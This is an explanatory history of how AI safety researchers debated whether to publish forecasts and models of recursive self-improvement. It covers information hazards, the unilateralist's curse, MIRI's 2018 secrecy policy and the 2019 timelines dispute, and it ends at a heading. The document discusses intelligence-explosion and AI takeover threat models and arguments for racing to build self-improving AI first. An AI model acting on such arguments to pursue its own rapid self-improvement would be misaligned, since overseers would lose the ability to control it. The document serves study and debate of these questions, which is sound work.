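# How AI safety researchers came to publish forecasts of recursive self-improvement

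## What recursive self-improvement is, and why discussing it was thought risky

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. If the effect is strong enough, years of progress could happen in months. AI safety researchers have discussed this possibility for decades, but for part of that time some of them doubted that they should discuss it in public, because a persuasive account of self-improving AI might lead somebody to build it. By 2025 and 2026, many people in the same circles were publishing equations for the speed of the process and month-by-month stories of how it might unfold.

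Those circles are small and they overlap. One of the oldest organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which in 2018 made secrecy the default for its research results. Much of the argument takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the second of which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The circles also include grant-funded forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, and the safety staff of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. As an example of the overlap, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) carries the names of Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others.

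### From Good's machine to automated research

The argument is older than any of these groups. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

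In his classic account of recursive self-improvement, I. J. Good argued for building an ultraintelligent machine soon. His abstract opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His enthusiasm is some evidence that the idea attracts people as readily as it alarms them.

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, presented the argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also claimed that each advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. This claim bears on later disputes over secrecy because, if it is right, a few worried researchers would achieve very little by staying silent. Vinge did think, though, that people could still influence the conditions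 under which the change began.

Present-day accounts describe the loop in terms of labour. In Chan and colleagues' account, AI systems first take over more of the work of AI research, which amounts to hiring a larger and faster workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Software matters most in the near term because a lab can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips need years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues calculate that at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

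Several things could slow recursive self-improvement. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Modellers use a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r, to describe part of the balance between acceleration and these limits. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but think it is consistent with an explosion.

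The loop is already partly running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, a stricter definition than the one above, and says "we are not there yet". People still choose which problems matter and which results to trust. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

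It is harder to say how much faster this makes progress. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In the LessWrong post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) accepted that a crude form of the loop had begun but pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing acceleration.

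An intelligence explosion now usually means a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by the loop itself. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and is described by its speed. Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. A person can hold long timelines and expect a fast takeoff, or the reverse, but views on one often affect views on the other. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* illustrates the connection. It guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring a speedup of around eight times. Anthropic had implied that doubling progress would require an uplift some ten times what it observed. On the paper's numbers, a true fourfold gain would make timelines much shorter.

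### Information hazards

Most of the vocabulary for discussing the risks of publishing comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside the harm that false information can do. He classified the hazards by the form in which the information spreads and by the kind of harm that follows.

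An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared team with that idea can work out the details, and a demonstration that such a bomb is possible helps them further.

An attention hazard arises when somebody makes a potent idea more salient. For example, a person who wants to do harm must search among countless methods. If defenders talk constantly about viral attacks, they signal that viruses are a promising place to look, which shortens the search. Bostrom says the risk grows "even when these ideas or data are already 'known'", and he calls it a mistake to suppose that further discussion of a public idea can do no further harm. So the reply that everybody has already heard of self-improving AI addresses the idea hazard but not the attention hazard. It would address both only if the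 people who might act on the idea were already paying it about as much attention as they ever will.

Concealing an idea can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

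Bostrom's analysis fits AI imperfectly. Many of his examples involve an enemy who means harm, whereas a company that sets out to build self-improving AI usually expects to do good. His category of development hazard fits better, since it covers progress in a field that leads to capabilities with bad consequences, whether or not there is an enemy. He had in mind the physicists who entered their profession for the joy of discovery and found themselves complicit in Hiroshima. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes a leading military power whose research leaks to its rival, so faster research doesn't widen its lead and only gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. People who worry about a race between AI labs have a similar situation in mind.

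Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance has dangers of its own and restrictions on information have often served special interests. His terms became common among the people who later argued about AI forecasts. *What are information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates his definitions for newcomers. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, has a tag for discussing information hazards, with the warning "Not for actual Information Hazards themselves".

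### When many people can publish

Even if every researcher weighs the hazards carefully, any one of them can publish without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that harmful information is more likely to be published as the number of people who could publish it grows. Suppose that N people could each release some information, that all of them care only about the common good, and that the true value of releasing it, V, is negative. Each person estimates V with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then one person wrongly publishes with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does so with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

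With V at −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone researcher publishes wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that someone publishes wrongly rises to about 50% with four researchers and 82% with ten. The group errs because its least worried member decides for everyone, even though no one in the model is selfish or has an estimate biased towards publication.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their reasoning, defer to a vote, or require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, a single agent should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, while each of four agents should act only if the estimate is above 1. Pooling is awkward when the dispute is about whether to disclose something, since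 telling colleagues may already disclose it.

One of their historical cases closely resembles the AI debate. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and vowed to tell no one. Others were making the same observation. When war broke out, fear of a German bomb led him to confide in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues decline to say whether he was wrong to speak.

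They also raise an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would presumably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past ages may have been so deferential that the curse benefited them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a later forum post, uses their concession about the historical record to defend unilateral action. The percentages also call for caution because they assume independent errors, while members of a small community who read the same essays tend to be wrong together. That makes a lone outlier less likely and a shared mistake more likely, and the shared mistake could as easily be too much silence as too little.

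Another consideration is which kind of work a publication speeds up. Differential progress means advancing safety work relative to capability work, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. Suppose safety researchers need ten more years to learn how to control a self-improving system, and developers need twelve to build one. A paper that saves the safety researchers one year and the developers four would help both groups, but developers would then build the system a year before safety researchers learned how to control it, instead of two years after.

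Automated research makes this tradeoff harder to assess, because the same system could work on safety or capability. OpenAI gives the prospect of automated safety researchers as one reason for pursuing automated research, but concedes that safety may not keep pace with capability. Similarly, governments can use a forecast to decide when to prepare, while developers can use it to decide when to speed up. Its net effect depends on which of them learns something new from it.

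### Five things a researcher can withhold

Arguments about openness go wrong when one side defends publishing a forecast and the other objects to releasing a method. A researcher studying recursive self-improvement has at least five kinds of information to publish or withhold, and Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to them differently.

- The claim that the loop is possible. This is mainly an idea hazard, since a capable developer who takes the claim seriously can look for the details alone. Good published it in 1965, so a new statement of it now adds mostly attention.

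- A technical insight that would help to build the loop, such as a better training method. Here the main risk is development hazard, because the insight directly advances the technology. It may travel as what Bostrom calls a data hazard, meaning specific information such as a blueprint, or as an idea hazard if a hint is enough. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. A commercial motive and a safety motive for such a redaction would look the same from outside.

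- An estimate of the loop's date. This is almost purely an attention hazard. A date tells nobody how to build anything, but a near one tells investors and governments that the matter is urgent.

- A model of its speed. Attention is again the main hazard, because a steep curve makes a small lead look decisive. There is a lesser idea hazard as well: a model that identifies computing power for experiments as the bottleneck also tells a developer where to spend money.

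- A detailed scenario. Its particular risk is what Bostrom calls evocation hazard, in which a vivid description sets off reactions that a dry account of the same events would not. A scenario in which a state or company wins by racing might also serve as a template for readers who would like to win.

A developer can publish some of these and withhold others in the same document. OpenAI has published a March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher and detailed figures on how its staff use agents. It also said it will balance further openness against the need to protect security and proprietary information.

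## Early public theory and MIRI's closed research policy of 2018

MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most of its results private is the best-known case of secrecy in AI safety. The decision applied to technical results, chiefly those of a new research programme, and not to all discussion of self-improving AI. By then, MIRI and its associates had spent a decade publicly explaining the general theory of an intelligence explosion.

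### The theory in public

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. When he looked harder at how such a system might behave, he decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making the technology safe.

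The fullest early argument about recursive self-improvement took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, record that it continued with a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011 and another post by Hanson in 2014. "Foom" was the participants' slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. MIRI gathered the posts into a free book with the same title (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

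Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small group with a few brilliant ideas doesn't get far ahead of everyone else.

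Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count as recursive self-improvement. Better tools left Engelbart's researchers with the same brains, whereas an AI could change the basic design of its own mind. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he expected that a process good at improving other processes would either flatline or "FOOM" when applied to itself, and he thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

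Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. He found that speed the hardest part to believe, because it was out of proportion to all earlier growth and left other teams no time to react. But he agreed that if AI really could take over so suddenly, and nobody could prevent other people's attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to get there first with an AI whose goals its makers had chosen carefully. So from 2008 ambitious developers could read, for free, both an account of the loop and an argument for starting it first.

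MIRI then took the theory to wider audiences. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" for an academic volume. While the chapter was under peer review, Muehlhauser invited comments on LessWrong in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. A preprint was available by the end of March 2012. The chapter gave a significant probability that people would create AI this century and listed the advantages of a digital mind, such as being easy to copy and edit. One commenter, who had never read an article about AI before, felt part of the target audience and found the discussion of "friendly AI" compelling and scary. Another doubted that copies would speed up research as much as the chapter implied, since a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. Muehlhauser and Salamon probably did not fear that the basic idea was dangerous,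 since they wrote an introduction to it for newcomers.

A year later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the dispute precisely enough for someone to model it. He asked how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

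Enrico Fermi's pile reached a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. The prompt neutrons, which emerged immediately, gave a k of only about 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946, which is below 1. If they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could stop the reaction after 28 minutes because he had understood this beforehand. Yudkowsky used the pile to distinguish three positions, though he did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

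- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each further step in performance costs exponentially more work, so an amount of work w returns only log(w). If the system reinvests that gain, it reaches log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, performance goes from 6.908 to 6.915 and then all but stops.

- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it roughly is for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more work and growth speeds up, with the economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year on Hanson's estimate. People have some chance to react.

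- In an "intelligence explosion", the prompt k is well above 1. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing power that already exists, and has no need to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was more likely, mainly because the evolution of human intelligence had not seemed to need exponentially more selection for each gain. He asked other researchers to formalise each position, compare the assumptions in a common table, and eventually fit a broad family of growth curves to history. The takeoff models that other people published a decade later were close to what he had described.

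He was much less hopeful about predicting timelines. He wrote that everyone at MIRI would love to know the date, but that it depended on too many unknowns: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His median was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, a researcher who had joined the 2008 debate. He declined to give a narrow date because he thought nobody could have one, and he did not say that publishing one would be dangerous.

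Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a general readership. In the book, the speed of takeoff depends on the system's rate of improvement, which equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, each improvement increases optimisation power, so takeoff is fast unless recalcitrance rises too.

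The public argument about takeoff speed continued in 2018, the year of MIRI's policy. That year Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, published "Takeoff Speeds", which revived some of Hanson's case for gradual change and added new arguments. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the 2008 debate as having iconic status among transhumanists, like that of the Scopes Trial.

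### Early arguments for secrecy

Some people in these circles had doubts about openness well before 2018, but their reasons differed from MIRI's later ones. In *Self-improving AGI*, a 2011 LessWrong thread, a contributor asked whether the community should become less outspoken as AI grew more plausible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) The contributor thought that talk was harmless and brought in recruits while the public took the subject for science fiction, but that people who came to believe it might try to stop the project, perhaps violently. The contributor recommended a "semi-stealthy" international effort modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The project's staff would tell outsiders that they were building roughly human-level AI and leave out the self-improvement.

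Most of the replies were hostile. One commenter pointed out that programmers find more mistakes when more people can read their code, which is why cryptographers distrust secret systems. Secret teams would also be less likely to warn each other about dangerous lines of research. If three such teams each had one insight that, on its own, produced an AI that was only superficially safe, they might never combine their insights. The same commenter thought that lying about a project would destroy trust in it, and that the essay had already made its author a liability to any honest project. Another commenter argued that secrecy helps a project that is fully funded and right about everything, but harms any other project by cutting it off from money, criticism and people who find bugs.

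Hanson had raised a related danger in 2008, warning that if a project announced that its AI would take over the world, other people might treat the announcement as a declaration of war. This could cause a serious conflict even if the AI could never have taken over. Yudkowsky replied that he was writing a computer program and had yet to stab anyone. Hanson and Yudkowsky argue the point at length in their book. They disagreed about the effects of stating an intention, which are separate from the effects of explaining how self-improvement might work.

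MIRI was also somewhat cautious about publishing. At the end of his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked for researchers who could write up results for publication, because MIRI wanted to make them accessible to the general public. But he also announced a private mailing list for qualified people, which would receive MIRI's own work on the subject first. Salamon later recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to check that logical induction was safe before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and it involves no practical engineering.

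### What MIRI withheld

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced the new policy that November in a post that many of his colleagues helped write. From then on, MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

The policy applied mainly to research that MIRI had begun in the previous year or so. Its older programme, Agent Foundations, studied how to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. The new work added software experiments. One aim was to find a basis for optimisation other than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI wanted a method that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares described these aims and said that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but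 he kept the technical details private.

In the same post, Soares openly called AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe and said that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. He also considered the spread of the basic argument an achievement. In 1998, he wrote, even serious people talked nonsense about AI risk, but by 2018 a 14-year-old could skip that stage by reading *Superintelligence*.

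MIRI intended to spend less time on persuasion, for reasons that had little to do with hazards. Soares thought that outreach already made up most of the work motivated by concern about AGI, and that MIRI was better suited to research. MIRI was therefore quieter after 2018 partly because it left more of the outreach to others.

MIRI also had several practical reasons for closing its research. It was in a hurry, and explaining unfinished ideas takes time. Soares called the work "deconfusion", meaning going from talking nonsense about a subject to thinking about it clearly. He compared MIRI's results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who explored electromagnetism by intuition over hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced it to a few equations. Few scientists needed the notebooks, and the rest could wait for Maxwell's equations. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's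 papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose, so he doubted that outsiders were losing much from the closure.

Soares put more weight on how the prospect of publication affected researchers' thinking. Knowing that an idea about safety might also help somebody build a dangerous system, they tended to shy away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. If everything they thought of had to be fit for publication, they would avoid the many ideas that were "only probably safe", which might include most of the deep insights. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely in closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a tedious process. Under the policy, they checked whether an idea was safe before telling the world, rather than before telling a colleague. Soares thought this was worthwhile even when the original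 fear turned out to be silly.

The evidence for this benefit is thin. It consists of what researchers at one organisation said about their own thinking, with no comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings. The effect is still plausible, and it requires only that researchers worry their work might be dangerous, even if it isn't.

### Two analogies for a safety insight

The remaining reason was that work on safety might speed up work on capability. Soares explained the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics.

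In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For the square root of a number between 2 and 3, it gives bounds of about 1.41 and 1.74, rounded outwards so that they always contain the true answer. This guarantees a limit on the error, but it doesn't make the calculation faster, and nobody will use it to build a more powerful computer. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were of this kind, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt them.

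Probability theory has a different history. It cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Yet probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still shape how researchers understand their algorithms. A mathematician working on probability centuries ago could not have foreseen the classifier. If a theory of safe optimisation turned out to be useful in the same way, other people might use it to build stronger systems without making them safe, so it was much less clear that publishing it would do good.

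Soares argued that nobody could tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, since the consequences of a deep idea might take five or ten years to appear. Because MIRI could not recall a result once it was published, he favoured a delay, possibly a very long one, during which MIRI could decide which results to develop and whether to share each one with the public or only with other careful groups. He admitted that delay would leave others less time to build on a result and might lead them to waste effort finding it for themselves.

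In Bostrom's vocabulary this is mainly a development hazard, which would exist even if no newspaper mentioned the result. When Soares summarized the reasons for the policy, he did not include the worry that talking about an intelligence explosion would draw people towards it. The policy is therefore only weak evidence that MIRI thought forecasts were too dangerous to publish.

The argument also depends on how soon AGI will arrive. Soares conceded that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's abstract work would have no time to influence capability research, and most of its effect would come from helping to make existing kinds of systems safe. So the case for secrecy was strongest if AGI was far away. People at MIRI disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and Soares was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. This is a reasonable way to handle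 the uncertainty, but by the same reasoning, anyone who becomes confident of short timelines has less reason to withhold this sort of research.

### What it cost, and who objected

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. With fewer chances to try out collaborations, it would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere and do less to speed up their work. Donors would have less information for deciding whether MIRI deserved support, and keeping secrets would take administrative effort and be socially awkward. Soares hoped to offset some of the damage to hiring and was not very worried about doing less to help outside scientists, but he thought MIRI would probably face the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not closed its research years earlier, but by 2018 money was less scarce and outreach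 seemed less like its particular strength.

Outside the community, the policy looked radical. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation of its kind to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction to the dangers of openness that its reporters had seen. The article concentrated on the fear of helping somebody build an uncontrolled machine and left out the arguments about haste and focus. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing. Jack Clark, then its policy director, thought MIRI's step was useful, if only to generate data about the consequences. But a closed programme generates rather poor data, because outsiders can see that papers have stopped appearing but not whether the unpublished work would have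 done any harm.

Readers were more sympathetic on LessWrong, where *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for building a research field, but a sensible one for an organisation that only wanted to make progress on the problem. He thought the argument from focus was almost trivially correct. David Manheim recognised the mental walls from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea for one.

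The critics were mostly concerned about the policy's effect on people who were not yet at MIRI. Donald Hobson pointed out that AGI was probably far enough off that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. He argued that a bright student who might join in five years would want to read MIRI's work now and start thinking along the right lines. He suggested that MIRI put rough notes online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that the area was safe. A doctoral student who posted as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on related problems and did not look forward to duplicating results that MIRI already had, though he thought the policy might still be beneficial.

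John Maxwell drew an analogy to NASA, which sometimes gives three teams the same specification and has their programs vote, on the theory that the programs are unlikely to share a bug. Several independent safety teams could protect against one another's blind spots in the same way, and in the best case somebody could combine the strengths of their approaches. Closed research allows the first benefit but hinders the second, because combining the approaches requires access to each team's work.

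Another commenter, rk, asked whether it was consistent to want secrecy for one kind of safety work and openness for another. If AGI needs deep new insights, research into those insights is risky to share. If developers can reach AGI by scaling up existing methods, research on making those methods safe may be harmless to publish. A person unsure which is true could support both policies.

MIRI soon had roughly such a case in Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 after an internship with Christiano at OpenAI and researched the safety of systems trained by machine learning. He kept his research public by default, and MIRI agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. He believed strongly in collaborating with both safety researchers and the wider machine-learning field, but he still planned to review his work for possible harms before releasing it. MIRI's rule also let people publish a project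 without much procedure if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public. The rule was meant to relieve researchers of the pressure to decide early whether to publish.

A rule of secrecy about technical results can also reduce public discussion of timelines and strategy, which became a matter of open dispute in 2019. A person who holds one important secret has to check every conversation for accidental leaks, and sometimes cannot give the true reasons for a belief. Many people in that position find it easier to say nothing, even about subjects that were never secret.

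In 2022 Conjecture, a London AI safety company, adopted a more graded information hazard policy, which sorted projects into secret, private and public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, only specified groups could know about a private one, and anyone could discuss a public one. MIRI had set a single default and allowed exceptions, whereas Conjecture made the audience for each project explicit. Staff therefore knew exactly whom they could talk to, which partly addressed the problem of accidental leaks. Much like MIRI, Conjecture wanted to avoid giving useful methods to people who were building more powerful AI, though its founders still warned about the technology in public.

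### From closed research to public warnings

In December 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's closed research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed, in that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The policy of secrecy is still hard to judge, because the research was speculative from the start and its failure doesn't prove that secrecy hurt it. But the expected gain in speed did not produce the result that was supposed to justify the policy's drawbacks.

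In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023. Its first priority was now policy, specifically seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Its second was communication with a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work. Research came third, though MIRI planned to continue it.

MIRI gave two main reasons. First, it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Second, it had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had thought possible. A *TIME* article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's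 most-read page for a week. Leading AI scientists and the heads of the largest labs signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom.

MIRI was making its arguments and policy advice public, which did not require it to publish any methods. It did not say that it had been wrong to withhold technical work, or that short timelines had removed the reason to withhold it, although Soares's 2018 argument points in that direction.

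MIRI had also changed what it wanted from the public. As late as 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that he would still be trying to build a friendly AI that improved itself rapidly. Widespread alarm could threaten that plan, as the LessWrong contributor of 2011 had feared. By 2023 MIRI wanted governments to stop everyone from building such AI, and public alarm had become useful. The earlier prediction that people who understood self-improving AI would try to prevent it now gave MIRI a reason to explain it to them.

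One MIRI staff member recorded a dissent from the change, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. The staff member also argued that technical evidence aimed at regulators and lab leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Some outside readers predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

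In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development.

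## The 2019 dispute over keeping timelines and strategy private

MIRI's 2018 policy covered technical results, but some people in the same circles were also reluctant to discuss in public when AGI would arrive, or what to do about it. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, attacked this reluctance in a LessWrong essay, "The AI Timelines Scam". Commenters argued the case for and against openness more fully than Taylor did in the essay.

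Taylor began with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would help other people build AGI sooner. A colleague told her that this was a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor did not think that most of the people involved were consciously lying, and she allowed that some researchers might have private evidence. She complained that both money and fear give people an incentive to predict that AGI is near.

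The founder of the Human Brain Project, for example, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, though by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. In 1982, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project frightened American industry, and some American scientists later admitted privately that their colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to win government support. Taylor heard something similar in conversations about AI risk. People told her that they had to build AGI before less careful developers did, and had to discuss strategy privately so those developers wouldn't get the wrong ideas.

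Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at non-profits, not in industry. Another commenter listed eminent researchers who had said that AGI was far away, and thought researchers leaned towards long timelines because they feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed. Later events have also counted against Taylor's doubts about short timelines. One commenter returned to the thread six years later and conceded that the "boosters" had been right in 2019 to say that people underrated AI. But people with short timelines could still have been wrong to hide their reasons, even if they were right about the date.

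### Technology X and technology Y

The main defence of privacy came from Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and helped run LessWrong but was writing in a personal capacity. Vaniver argued that if somebody expects AGI soon because technologies X and Y may fit together neatly, announcing this makes it more likely that someone else will combine them and that AGI will arrive soon. Vaniver thought that open discussion of whether nuclear weapons were possible would have done similar harm, since physicists might have had private information about the answer. Vaniver admitted that people who keep their reasoning to themselves will not find out if others have already tried to combine X and Y and failed. Private conversations recover some of that information.

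The history of the atomic bomb includes a close parallel, in which one idea depended on another. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its military uses. The missing piece was nuclear fission, which became public knowledge in January 1939. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, only two people had thought of the chain reaction in the previous six years. After the news of fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. So keeping an idea secret may achieve a good deal while a discovery it depends on is missing, but very little once that discovery is public. A researcher who withholds an idea about AI has to guess which situation applies.

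Szilárd then persuaded Fermi and others to withhold results, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published theirs in March and April 1939. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of the episode by Katja Grace, who concluded that Joliot-Curie's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. She also thought Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The episode gives Vaniver's analogy some support, but it also shows how easily one dissenter can end a policy of silence.

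Ord's account gives a better argument for reticence than Vaniver's, because it applies even when a researcher gives only a date, without mentioning X or Y. Governments did not know how much a bomb would cost, even to the nearest order of magnitude, or whether it would take years or decades. If they spent too little, they would lose the money and get no weapon. Learning that a bomb was feasible gave them just "a single bit of information", but from it they knew that the investment would pay off. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, the year its spies reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, and expanded it again after Hiroshima. A short timeline from a well-informed researcher might reassure an investor in the same way, though it would be much weaker evidence than rival governments' programmes or an actual explosion.

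The same history shows how secrecy lets mistakes go uncorrected. For two years, scientists in the American programme did not realise that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until British scientists pointed it out. German scientists apparently never considered a fast-neutron bomb at all. That was good for Germany's enemies, but researchers who are trying to make AI safe need their errors corrected.

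### Four costs of silence

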